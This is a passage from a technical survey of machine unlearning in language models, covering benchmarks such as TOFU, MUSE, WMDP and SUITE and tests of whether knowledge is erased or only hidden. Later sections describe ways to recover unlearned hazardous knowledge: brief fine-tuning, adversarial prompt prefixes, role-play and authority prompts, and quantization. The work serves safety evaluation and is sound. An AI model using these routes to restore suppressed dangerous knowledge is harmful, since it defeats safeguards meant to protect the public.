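They compute this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference model. Let $F(r)$ be the share of questions with a ratio of at most $r$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two models' curves:

$$D = \max_r \left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{reference}}(r)\right|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Before a model had unlearned any of 20 authors, its forget quality was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Zhang and colleagues count any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

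A high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference, and tests with fewer questions detect fewer differences. With two authors to forget, there are 40 questions, and the usual large-sample formula gives a p-value of about 0.40 for a gap of 0.2, which passes easily. With 20 authors, there are 400 questions, and the same gap gives a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Forget quality therefore can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes.

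The test can also miss a single surviving fact. If an unlearned model matched the reference on 39 of 40 questions and reproduced the last answer perfectly, the gap would be at most 0.025 and the p-value close to 1. That result is reasonable for the model as a whole, but inadequate for a person whose address was the surviving answer.

To measure what the model kept, Maini and colleagues test three sets of questions at increasing distance from the target: other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. They apply three measures to each set and take the harmonic mean of the nine results, which drops sharply if even one score is very low. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

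None of the four methods tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 when removing knowledge of two invented authors. Some reached it on the larger tasks, but only by making the model unusable. When gradient difference was used to remove ten authors from Llama 2 7B, scores fell sharply for other invented authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for world facts. This fits the expectation that unlearning does the most damage to knowledge similar to its target.

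TOFU supplies the forget and retain sets, whereas an operator handling a real unlearning request has to find the data for both. It also tests only the removal of everything about a person, not the removal of a single fact about them.

Other researchers have tested the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) brings together nine methods and 16 evaluations from TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, with more than 450 saved models, and adds a test of whether each metric is faithful and robust. A faithful metric separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. A robust metric gives a result that still holds after someone modifies the model, for instance by fine-tuning it briefly. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied the same idea to 13 metrics for a model that reads both text and images. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was the most faithful but was less robust than the truth ratio. BLEU, a simple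 measure of word overlap, had the best combined score.

### Six requirements for real text

TOFU's questions and answers are short. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used longer texts, the Harry Potter novels and a collection of BBC news articles. They say the owner of a text might want the model not to reproduce it word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that it was in the training data. The company running the model wants the model to keep its other abilities, and wants to be able to remove large amounts of text and handle one removal request after another.

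To test whether a model reveals its training data, Lee and colleagues use a membership inference attack, which guesses from a text's probability whether the model trained on it. They measure how well the attack separates the forgotten articles from articles the model never saw, using a score called AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 mean perfect separation. The leak is the relative difference from the reference model:

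$$\text{leak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

Some of their results for the news articles are below. The other three columns measure word overlap with the correct text or answers.

| Model | Verbatim text | Questions on forgotten articles | Leak | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
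| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

The reference model scores 33.1 on articles it was not trained on, presumably because it can guess some answers and its answers share ordinary words with the correct ones. A score of zero is therefore a warning sign, and the models that reached it had also lost everything else. Gradient ascent comes close to passing the privacy test, in which Lee and colleagues accept a leak of up to 5% in either direction, probably because it ruins the model, which then assigns about the same low probability to all articles.

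GradDiff's leak of 108.1% corresponds to an AUC of 0.98, since the reference model's AUC was 0.47. Unlearning had made the forgotten articles so improbable that an attacker could pick out nearly all of them. A person who wanted to hide that their medical record had been used in training would be no better off than before unlearning.

Models also kept less of the knowledge they were meant to retain when Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and less still when they split the larger set into four successive requests. Their benchmark covers only models with 7 billion weights and doesn't examine their activations.

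### Knowledge from pretraining

TOFU and MUSE both plant the target knowledge by fine-tuning, so a reference model can be trained without repeating pretraining. MUSE uses news published after its base model was released and, for the novels, a model whose pretraining data did not include them. But planted knowledge enters the model late, from a few known texts, and little of the model's other knowledge depends on it. Pretraining repeats a well-known fact in many wordings and alongside many related facts. Methods that succeed in removing planted knowledge may therefore not work as well on knowledge learned in pretraining. The size of the difference can't be determined from the benchmarks' results because they use different models and scores.

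*The WMDP Benchmark* tests hazardous knowledge that models already have from pretraining, so unlearning can start from an ordinary released model (*ICCU*, 2026). The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each. *TULIP* (2026) now counts 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry.

Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the benchmark covers knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related. The developers sort knowledge into three levels. For biology, these are general biology, which the model should keep; expert-level virology, which the benchmark tests; and the making of bioweapons, which they hope to block by removing the expert-level virology. They also withheld 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions,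 both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a proxy.

The benchmark's first unlearning method lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know an answer, these scores imply that it knew about 54% of the answers before unlearning and about 6% after. Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test used to measure what was kept, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But this average across 57 subjects obscured steep drops in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targeted knowledge. Scores in college biology and computer science held up.

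Multiple-choice tests can also overstate forgetting, because they only check which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. A model that can no longer choose a letter when a question mentions viruses would score about 25%, even if it could still answer correctly in free text.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people as targets and provides only a name and a short description for each, with no forget set or retain set for training. Jin and colleagues suggest having the model itself write the texts to be forgotten. The test has 13,131 questions about the targets, including sentences to complete and questions designed to trick the model into answering, and 11,379 about related people and things. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that teaching the model the knowledge before unlearning it would defeat the benchmark's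 purpose.

The scores depended heavily on how the knowledge was tested. With Llama 3 8B, refusal training lowered the score on ordinary questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but on incomplete sentences only from 85.9 to 72.7, because the model had learned to decline questions and could still complete sentences. NPO lowered the two scores to 21.0 and 33.4. Both methods also damaged neighbouring knowledge, where the score fell from 90.7 to 67.4 after refusal training and to 72.6 after NPO. Removing knowledge of many people at once was harder, and gradient ascent began to severely damage the model at 30 people.

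Researchers who test unlearning on a model's existing knowledge have to check that the model had that knowledge, because a fact it never knew will look perfectly forgotten. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They then used the same questions on Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, which scored just 47.4 on the ordinary ones before any unlearning, so its low scores afterwards partly reflect what it never knew.

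### The Challenger disaster

None of these benchmarks marks the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep in much detail. Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, released in July 2026, to mark that boundary for four real topics. For the 1986 Challenger disaster, they listed 25 facts and wrote the following kinds of questions.

| Side | Type | What a question might ask |
|---|---|---|
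| Forget | Direct | How long after liftoff Challenger broke apart |
| Forget | Reverse | Which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds |
| Forget | Indirect | How long the flight that ended in disaster in January 1986 had lasted |
| Retain | Semantic | When Challenger first flew; facts about the shuttle Columbia; other accidents |
| Retain | Syntactic | How many seconds Usain Bolt needed for the 100 metres |
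| Retain | Lexical | How deep the Challenger Deep is |
| Retain | General | When Julius Caesar died |

The semantic questions come in 16 grades, from facts about the shuttle to distant topics. The syntactic questions have the same form as a forget question but a different subject, and the lexical questions use a word from the target with a different meaning. Methods are trained on some of the retain questions and tested on others, including five grades of distant topics that are absent from training. Training also uses direct and reverse forget questions, while indirect ones appear only in the test.

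Each forget question comes in 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it. This is much stricter than averaging across wordings. If each of the 45 wordings across all three question types had an independent 5% chance of revealing a fact, a tester would extract it 90% of the time. Real wordings are not independent, but somebody trying to extract a fact can also ask more than once.

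To see what simpler benchmarks miss, Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B on data modelled on an earlier benchmark, with only direct forget questions and semantic retain questions. After unlearning with RMU, the model could still produce 4% of the facts when asked directly. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and with reverse questions it was 100%. The untouched model scored 92%, 92% and 100%. Slightly different questions could therefore recover almost everything RMU seemed to have removed. NPO also looked fairly good on direct questions, at 16%, but reverse questions still recovered 92% of the facts.

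They then trained on SUITE's own data. The table gives the share of facts that at least one wording of any type still brought out, and the average accuracy on the retain questions. The PDU method treats unlearning as constrained optimisation.

| Method | Facts known, older-style data | Facts known, SUITE data | Retain accuracy, older-style data | Retain accuracy, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
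| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Better data helped every method except RMU to forget, and NPO improved by more than the difference between most methods. But much of the improvement came from adding reverse questions to the training data, so the methods had been trained on that form of question. Indirect questions are a fairer test because no method was trained on them. On direct and indirect questions together, recall of the 25 facts fell from 28% to 12% with NPO, from 12% to 4% with GradDiff, from 80% to 68% with RMU, and from 24% to 20% with PDU, a difference of only one fact for PDU.

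Peleg and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on the Challenger topic, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. When they removed all four topics one after another from the same model, the average share of facts remaining was 38% for GradDiff, 33% for PDU, 29% for NPO, 14% for JensUn and 3% for JensUn++.

On the retain side, the grades show damage that averages hide. The original model answered 44% of the questions about Challenger's other history. Training on the older-style data with GradDiff, JensUn, RMU or JensUn++ reduced this to zero, even though the last three methods changed the average by only about four to five points. In the run with four topics, GradDiff lowered the score on the closest retain questions from 44.0% to 17.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.0% to 57.2%.

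SUITE has no retrained reference model because its facts come from pretraining, so it is unclear what a model that had never been trained on the disaster would score. NASA flew only a handful of shuttles, so such a model might well guess "Challenger" when asked a reverse question, and the scoring would count one lucky guess in 15 as knowledge. A score of 0% may reflect consistent refusal more than resemblance to a model without the knowledge.

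### Inference, pictures and old code

SUITE's indirect questions mostly describe a thing without naming it. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six other reasoning structures. Suppose a model should forget that Louis Joseph was a French citizen. A chain question asks on which continent he held citizenship. An elimination question gives several candidate countries and rules out all but one. A *modus tollens* question, which reasons back from a consequence that fails, might ask whether he could join a club that admits only people who are not French. Qian and colleagues measured the share of the original model's accuracy that each unlearning method removed. One of these methods, task vector, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the change from the original weights. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

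| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

Most earlier tests of inference used chains, and the task vector method appeared more than twice as effective on chains as it did against *modus tollens*. No inference structure was hardest for every method, so a benchmark can't test only one structure and assume that every method does at least as well on the others.

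The figures are harder to interpret than those for direct questions. An elimination question may partly supply its own answer, so a model could get it right without retaining the fact. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost either the fact or the ability to reason. PALU, one method in the study, halved Llama's score on a separate set of reasoning tasks.

Tests of forgetting can also replace a name with a picture. For *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 250 people, landmarks and other things that models recognise both by name and by sight. They asked each question in two forms, such as "Where was Taylor Swift born?" and "Where was the person in this photograph born?" When they used NPO to train Qwen3-VL 8B on text alone, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 49.8% on the text questions, but only from 82.6% to 71.0% on the picture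 questions. Forgetting carried over better when they trained with pictures, which lowered accuracy to 45.2% on picture questions and 62.9% on text questions. One possible reason is that text training teaches the model to react to the name, much as the RMU-trained model reacted to the word "Challenger", and a question about a photograph doesn't contain the name.

Unlearning has an obvious use in programming, where no privacy is at stake. Developers of software libraries regularly deprecate old functions, which means they advise against using them and may later remove them, but models keep suggesting them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, collected 145 such functions from eight Python libraries. They argue that unlearning suits the task better than editing, because there is often more than one good replacement. In one example, a model completed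 the same piece of code five times. It used the old function once, its official successor once, and other approaches three times. An edit that promoted the successor could displace the other approaches.

The test included a piece of code only if the model used the deprecated function in at least one of five attempts. It then measured whether the model avoided the function both there and in new code, and whether the model still completed unrelated code as before. Of eight methods tried on three small coding models, gradient difference best balanced forgetting and retention. Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were considerably harder to remove, perhaps because the model had seen fewer examples of the alternatives or none of the warnings. Gradient difference produced mostly gibberish when Peleg and colleagues asked about the topics it had removed, so a ranking based on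 one kind of knowledge may not hold for another.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model that answers an indirect question may have retrieved the stored fact by another route or inferred it from knowledge it was supposed to keep. The length of Challenger's last flight, 73 seconds, is almost impossible to infer, so a model that gives the number must have stored it. Other facts are easier to infer. Suppose a family asks for a man's year of birth to be forgotten, but the model must keep the date of his death and his age when he died. Subtracting his age from the year of his death narrows the year of birth to two possibilities.

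Often nobody notices in advance that a retain question is connected to the knowledge being removed. If a model is meant to forget the Challenger disaster, a question about the origin of the shuttle Endeavour may seem to belong in the retain set, but the answer reveals that Challenger was lost, because NASA built Endeavour to replace it. In MUSE, the retain set for the Harry Potter novels is a fan encyclopaedia about the same story. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a model from reproducing the books, but it would make no sense if the aim were to remove the model's knowledge of the story.

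Jin and colleagues see an advantage in using people as targets, because the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is then clear. In their example, a model that forgets Stephen King should forget who wrote *The Shining* but remember who played Jack Torrance in the film. Even here the boundary is less clear than they suggest, since it is not obvious whether the model should forget that the film is based on a novel by King. Maini and colleagues ask what it would mean to forget a former president or a global pop star, and expect most real requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents.

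The difficulty can be put as four requirements:

1. The model never gives the target fact, however people ask.
2. It keeps every fact in the retain set.
3. It keeps its ability to reason.
4. The target follows from the retained facts by steps the model can take.

If the last three requirements hold, the model can work out the target fact, so it can meet the first only by withholding the answer, which is suppression. A user could still ask for the retained facts one at a time and do the last step alone. Demanding complete removal of such a fact is therefore incoherent unless someone drops one of the requirements.

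Deep unlearning removes some facts that would otherwise be retained. Weakening the model's reasoning would also work, but few developers would accept the damage to everything else the model does.

The remaining option is to relax the first requirement, so that the unlearned model only has to be no better at producing the fact than the retrained reference model. This requirement can always be met, because the reference model meets it. Unlike an absolute ban on the right answer, it also allows for partial inferences, such as guessing a person's birthplace from their surname. But if someone's home address follows from two other facts, they would have to ask for one of those facts to be removed as well.

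For hazardous knowledge, the reference standard is irrelevant, because a developer wants the model to be unable to help, however it learned the information. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore accepts some over-forgetting and removes expert virology that is not dangerous in itself. More must be removed from a model that reasons better, since it can derive more from the same retained facts. Over-forgetting makes the model less useful to legitimate users, so the benchmark's developers suggest giving approved virologists and security researchers access to the original model. They did not unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

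## Whether the knowledge is erased or only hidden

The tests described so far examine a model's answers, so they don't establish whether its weights still hold the target knowledge. To find out, researchers have to go beyond ordinary questions, for instance by training the model a little further. If the knowledge appears, they then have to determine whether it was still in the weights or came from the test itself.

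### A definition of erasure

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure by asking what would happen if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, the training texts would say so, and training would produce slightly different weights. Unlearning has erased the date if the final weights no longer differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

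$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits facts that can't be inferred from other information in the model. For example, rough information about what the organisation does can be enough to rule out a medieval founding date, even if the model hasn't stored the real one.

Nobody can check this condition directly, because that would mean training many models on different versions of history. A more practical definition compares the unlearned model with an equally able model that never learned the material. The knowledge is erased if no further training, prompting or change to the weights recovers it more easily from the unlearned model than from the other. It is only suppressed if ordinary questions fail to recover it but one of these methods succeeds. Suppressed knowledge resembles what neuroscientists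 call a silent engram, a stored memory that natural cues no longer bring back.

A single test that recovers the knowledge is enough to prove it was only suppressed, but no number of failed tests can prove it was erased, because a better test might still recover it. Methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as the input filters and activation changes that *K-Bench* (2026) describes, don't need a test because the knowledge is still in the weights.

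### The argument from relearning

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model briefly and measure how fast the target knowledge returns. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. If a model's weights no longer hold some knowledge, the model should relearn it no faster than it would learn it afresh.
2. Unlearned models relearn it faster.
3. Therefore their weights still held it.

Relearning the target knowledge faster than in the original training is little evidence that it was only hidden. A finished model learns a new fact faster than a half-trained one, because it already has the language and background knowledge that the fact requires. The fair comparison is with a model that has the same knowledge except for the target.

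Most relearning tests don't compare the unlearned model with a model that lacks the knowledge. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), relearning brought back 91% of the WMDP score that gradient ascent had removed, and 95% of what NPO had removed. These figures may overstate how much knowledge the two methods left in place, because they don't account for how much a model without the knowledge would have learned from the same training. Deeb and Roger consider the missing baseline the main weakness of earlier relearning tests.

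Quick relearning is stronger evidence that knowledge was only hidden when that knowledge is a fact rather than a capability. A model that has lost all its Korean may keep general features for handling grammar, which would help it relearn Korean even though they aren't knowledge of Korean. No comparable features would help it relearn a stranger's birthday.

Slow relearning is poor evidence of erasure, because a developer can train for it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the delay before knowledge returns as both a measure for comparing methods and a quantity to maximise. A long delay may then mean only that the weights have become harder to train back toward that knowledge.

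### Testing facts that the relearning never mentions

Deeb and Roger avoid the baseline problem by testing the model on facts that it did not see during relearning. They split the forget set at random into two parts, $T$ and $V$, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. The facts are independent, so knowing the dates of 600 historical events does not reveal the date of another one. If the model can answer questions about $V$ after fine-tuning on $T$, it must still have had the answers after unlearning. Training and testing on the same facts would not support this conclusion, since the model could have learned them again.

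They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts from pretraining were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. Each set had five groups of 157 facts, with four groups for $T$ and one for $V$. They adjusted each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained knowledge, and calculated

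$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The recovery rate for pretrained knowledge was at least 88% with every method. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing among four options already gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%, so the unlearned model would have regained 81% of the original's lead over guessing.

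Two controls with invented birthdays support the test. In the first, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$, so the training taught it very little about the other birthdays. In the second, Deeb and Roger stored the birthdays using only the first half of the model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the birthdays were certainly still in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after training on other birthdays, which shows that the test can detect suppressed knowledge. The first control is harder to run on real historical facts because no comparable model lacks them. The claim that those facts are independent of each other rests mostly on how the researchers chose them.

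The results were different for birthdays learned by fine-tuning the whole model. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so these models scored below 35% on $V$, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the birthdays. The two methods either erased the birthdays or hid them in a way that the test missed. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. That would be one more reason to doubt that results on planted facts, such as TOFU's, carry over to pretrained knowledge.

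The test would also miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because restoring some facts would not help restore the others.

### Two students of the same teacher

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built the retrained reference model that most relearning tests lack. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean text, and a reference model of the same design, which they call the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost exactly.

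The researchers then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, while the one that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster at every learning rate. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the skills to remove, had the same outcome.

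The old weights must have retained something useful for the removed skill. The Korean text cannot explain the difference, because all three models were trained on the same text. The bilingual model's original training used twice as much text as the oracle's, which might have made it a faster learner in general, but that does not explain the arithmetic experiment, where both models had trained for the same number of steps.

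This result shows that comparing an unlearned model's outputs with those of a retrained reference model can miss retained knowledge. The student with the old weights matched the reference almost perfectly but had not lost the knowledge. These models were tiny and the targets were broad skills, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest the same for facts in a model eighty times as large. Starting from random weights did work, so Lee and colleagues propose distillation, or training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs, as a remedy.

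### Forgetting that cannot be reversed

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions under which unlearned knowledge does not come back. They call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning restores roughly the original performance. Forgetting is truly irreversible only if it resists this fine-tuning and is limited to the forget set. The second condition distinguishes it from a general collapse of the model.

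In one series of experiments, the model Yi-6B received 100 removal requests, one after another. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning, at two learning rates. The random-label method trains the model on wrong tokens.

| Method | Learning rate | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
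| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Random labels | 0.000005 | 0.1% → 80.8% | 0.4% → 65.3% |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 51.0% → 82.7% | 52.3% → 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Random labels | 0.00003 | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |

At the lower learning rate, a model that seemed to have lost everything recovered completely. At the higher rate, the model recovered neither the targeted knowledge nor the knowledge it was supposed to keep. None of these runs produced forgetting that was both permanent and selective.

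Xu and colleagues link the difference between erased and hidden knowledge to how widely unlearning changes the network. A small change near the output can ruin the network's answers while leaving the earlier layers' activations almost unchanged, whereas large changes across many layers distort the activations permanently.

Some of the relearning used the forget set itself, so high accuracy afterwards is weak evidence that the knowledge was only hidden. Training on the forget set probably also explains why several models ended up above their original score. The activations are stronger evidence, because they returned to their earlier pattern about equally well when the relearning text was unrelated to the forget set, and unrelated text could not have taught the model those facts. Similar activations still do not guarantee that every fact is back.

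### Whether the tests put the knowledge back

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests give the model the knowledge they seem to uncover. They wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model that predates TOFU, on some of the questions. The model then did significantly better on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. The biographies evidently share patterns, so relearning some of them can teach a model something about the rest.

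This is a strong objection to any test that retrains a model on some TOFU questions and measures it on similar ones, and to relearning on the forget set without a comparison model. It is weaker against Deeb and Roger, who measured leakage between birthdays and found little. It hardly affects the experiment with the two students, because all three models learned whatever there was to learn from the Korean text.

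Prompts can also bring in information. Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier test that placed a computer-selected text of 100 tokens before every WMDP biology question and raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a text can carry up to

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Recording the correct option for 55% of 1,300 questions, at two bits each, takes 1,430 bits. The text could therefore have contained the answers.

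However, a text can be long enough to hold the answers without containing them. The earlier researchers selected their text using fewer than ten questions, so it could include answers to other questions only if the selection process had drawn them from a model that knew them. Feng and colleagues tried to demonstrate this kind of transfer by selecting a text with the help of a model that had memorised the test. The text raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, but that model already knew some biology, and the text may only have helped it choose the right letter.

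Their argument that results depend on the answer format is harder to dismiss. In the test with the 100-token text, accuracy was 53.9% when scored by the letter the model preferred, but 26.3% when scored by the answer it wrote out. Fine-tuning also restored the original score on letters, while scores based on the text of the answers recovered less, especially after NPO. They recommend that researchers report results in several formats and state how much information a test could have added.

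Some results are difficult to explain as reteaching. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a case in which RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five harmless examples from the retain set, which cannot contain the answers to hundreds of virology questions, raised it to 62.4%.

A 2026 replication further trained six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. The RMU version's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model, while its MMLU score fell slightly. A gradient difference version also improved on the biology questions, but its MMLU score more than doubled, so the training had probably repaired general damage.

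The replication also included a check on whether the models could explain their recovered answers. Two RMU-type models were asked to explain the answers that had changed after another recovery test, which altered their activations. Only 40 to 47% of these explanations supported the correct answer. The rest contradicted it, made no sense or gave a letter without support. For answers that the same models had given correctly all along, the figure was still only 60 to 63%, so some of the failures reflect the unlearned models' general difficulty with explaining answers. The samples were small, but multiple-choice scores seem to exaggerate how much usable knowledge returns, although by less than the 40 to 47% figure alone suggests.

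### Rounding the weights

Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that this can restore knowledge the model had apparently forgotten, even without any new text.

*QUAIL* (2026) attributes the effect to the small size of the weight changes that unlearning makes. Quantisation divides the range of the weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, four bits give 16 steps, each 0.0125 wide. A weight that unlearning has moved by 0.0005 then has only about a 4% chance of rounding to a different step than before. With eight bits, the steps are 0.00078 wide and the chance is 64%. So at four bits, the rounded unlearned model can be nearly the same as the rounded original.

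Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that on MUSE's news articles, unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the forgotten articles at full precision and about 54% after quantization to four bits. Their scores for individual methods also rose, but by less. With NPO and a KL retain loss, the score on the forgotten articles rose from 36.6 to 53.7, and the score on retained articles rose from 33.3 to 48.8.

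They offer a different explanation from *QUAIL*'s, in which unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weights where it appears to have forgotten, and any small disturbance can push it out. Both effects may contribute. But the recovery of the retained articles fits *QUAIL*'s account better, because cancelling the changes made by unlearning would undo the damage to them along with the forgetting, while there is no obvious reason a random push would repair anything.

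Rounding is particularly good evidence of suppression because it answers the objection about reteaching. Simple rounding uses nothing except the weights. In the terms of Deeb and Roger's definition, with $Q$ for the rounding,

$$I(Q(U(\theta));\, Y) \le I(U(\theta);\, Y)$$

which means that processing the weights cannot add information about the answer. Whatever the rounded model knows about the forgotten articles was already in the unlearned weights.

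Failure to recover the knowledge this way is much weaker evidence. For example, a model trained with gradient ascent and no retain loss scored zero both before and after rounding, but the training had wrecked the model.

### Asking in other ways

Prompts leave the weights unchanged, so they test what any user of a model might be able to obtain. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tried eight types of prompt on models that had unlearned two TOFU authors. The prompts included role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical questions and sentences to complete. A second language model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as recovery. AltPO is related to NPO but also rewards plausible alternative answers.

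| Method | Forget quality | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | n/a | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

All four methods easily passed TOFU's usual threshold for forget quality, but they lowered the recovery rate by at most 14.7 percentage points. In the blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026), the Microsoft Research team describes this as a gap between seeming to forget information and making it hard to recover.

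However, these figures do not measure the share of facts still in the weights. At a threshold of 0.2, partly correct replies can count as recoveries, and so can plausible wrong answers. A person checked ten replies and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. Of the other three, two were wrong answers that the judge had counted as recoveries, and one was a real recovery that it had missed.

The study also lacks a recovery rate for a retrained reference model. Its main example is a prompt that got a model to name Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had never read about him might well guess the same from his surname. The unlearned models would be close to ideal if such a model had a recovery rate of 70%, but would have failed badly if its rate were 20%.

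Recovery also varied with the type of prompt. Rewording the question gave an average recovery rate of about 70%, and multiple-choice prompts gave 45 to 50% for every method except RMU. Plain translations of the questions into seven languages gave only 2.95%, but that rate was measured by word overlap with a reference answer, which could miss a correct reply in a different language or script from the reference. There is also no rate for the original model to compare it with.

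### Making relearning harder

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied why knowledge returns so quickly and tried to prevent it. They ranked the directions in a layer's activation space by how much the activations for the forget set vary along them. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and reflect patterns that many texts share. Unlearning mostly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that after $T$ relearning steps the share of the change reversed along direction $k$ is

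$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, relearning would have reversed 99% of the change along the dominant direction and 5% along the minor one.

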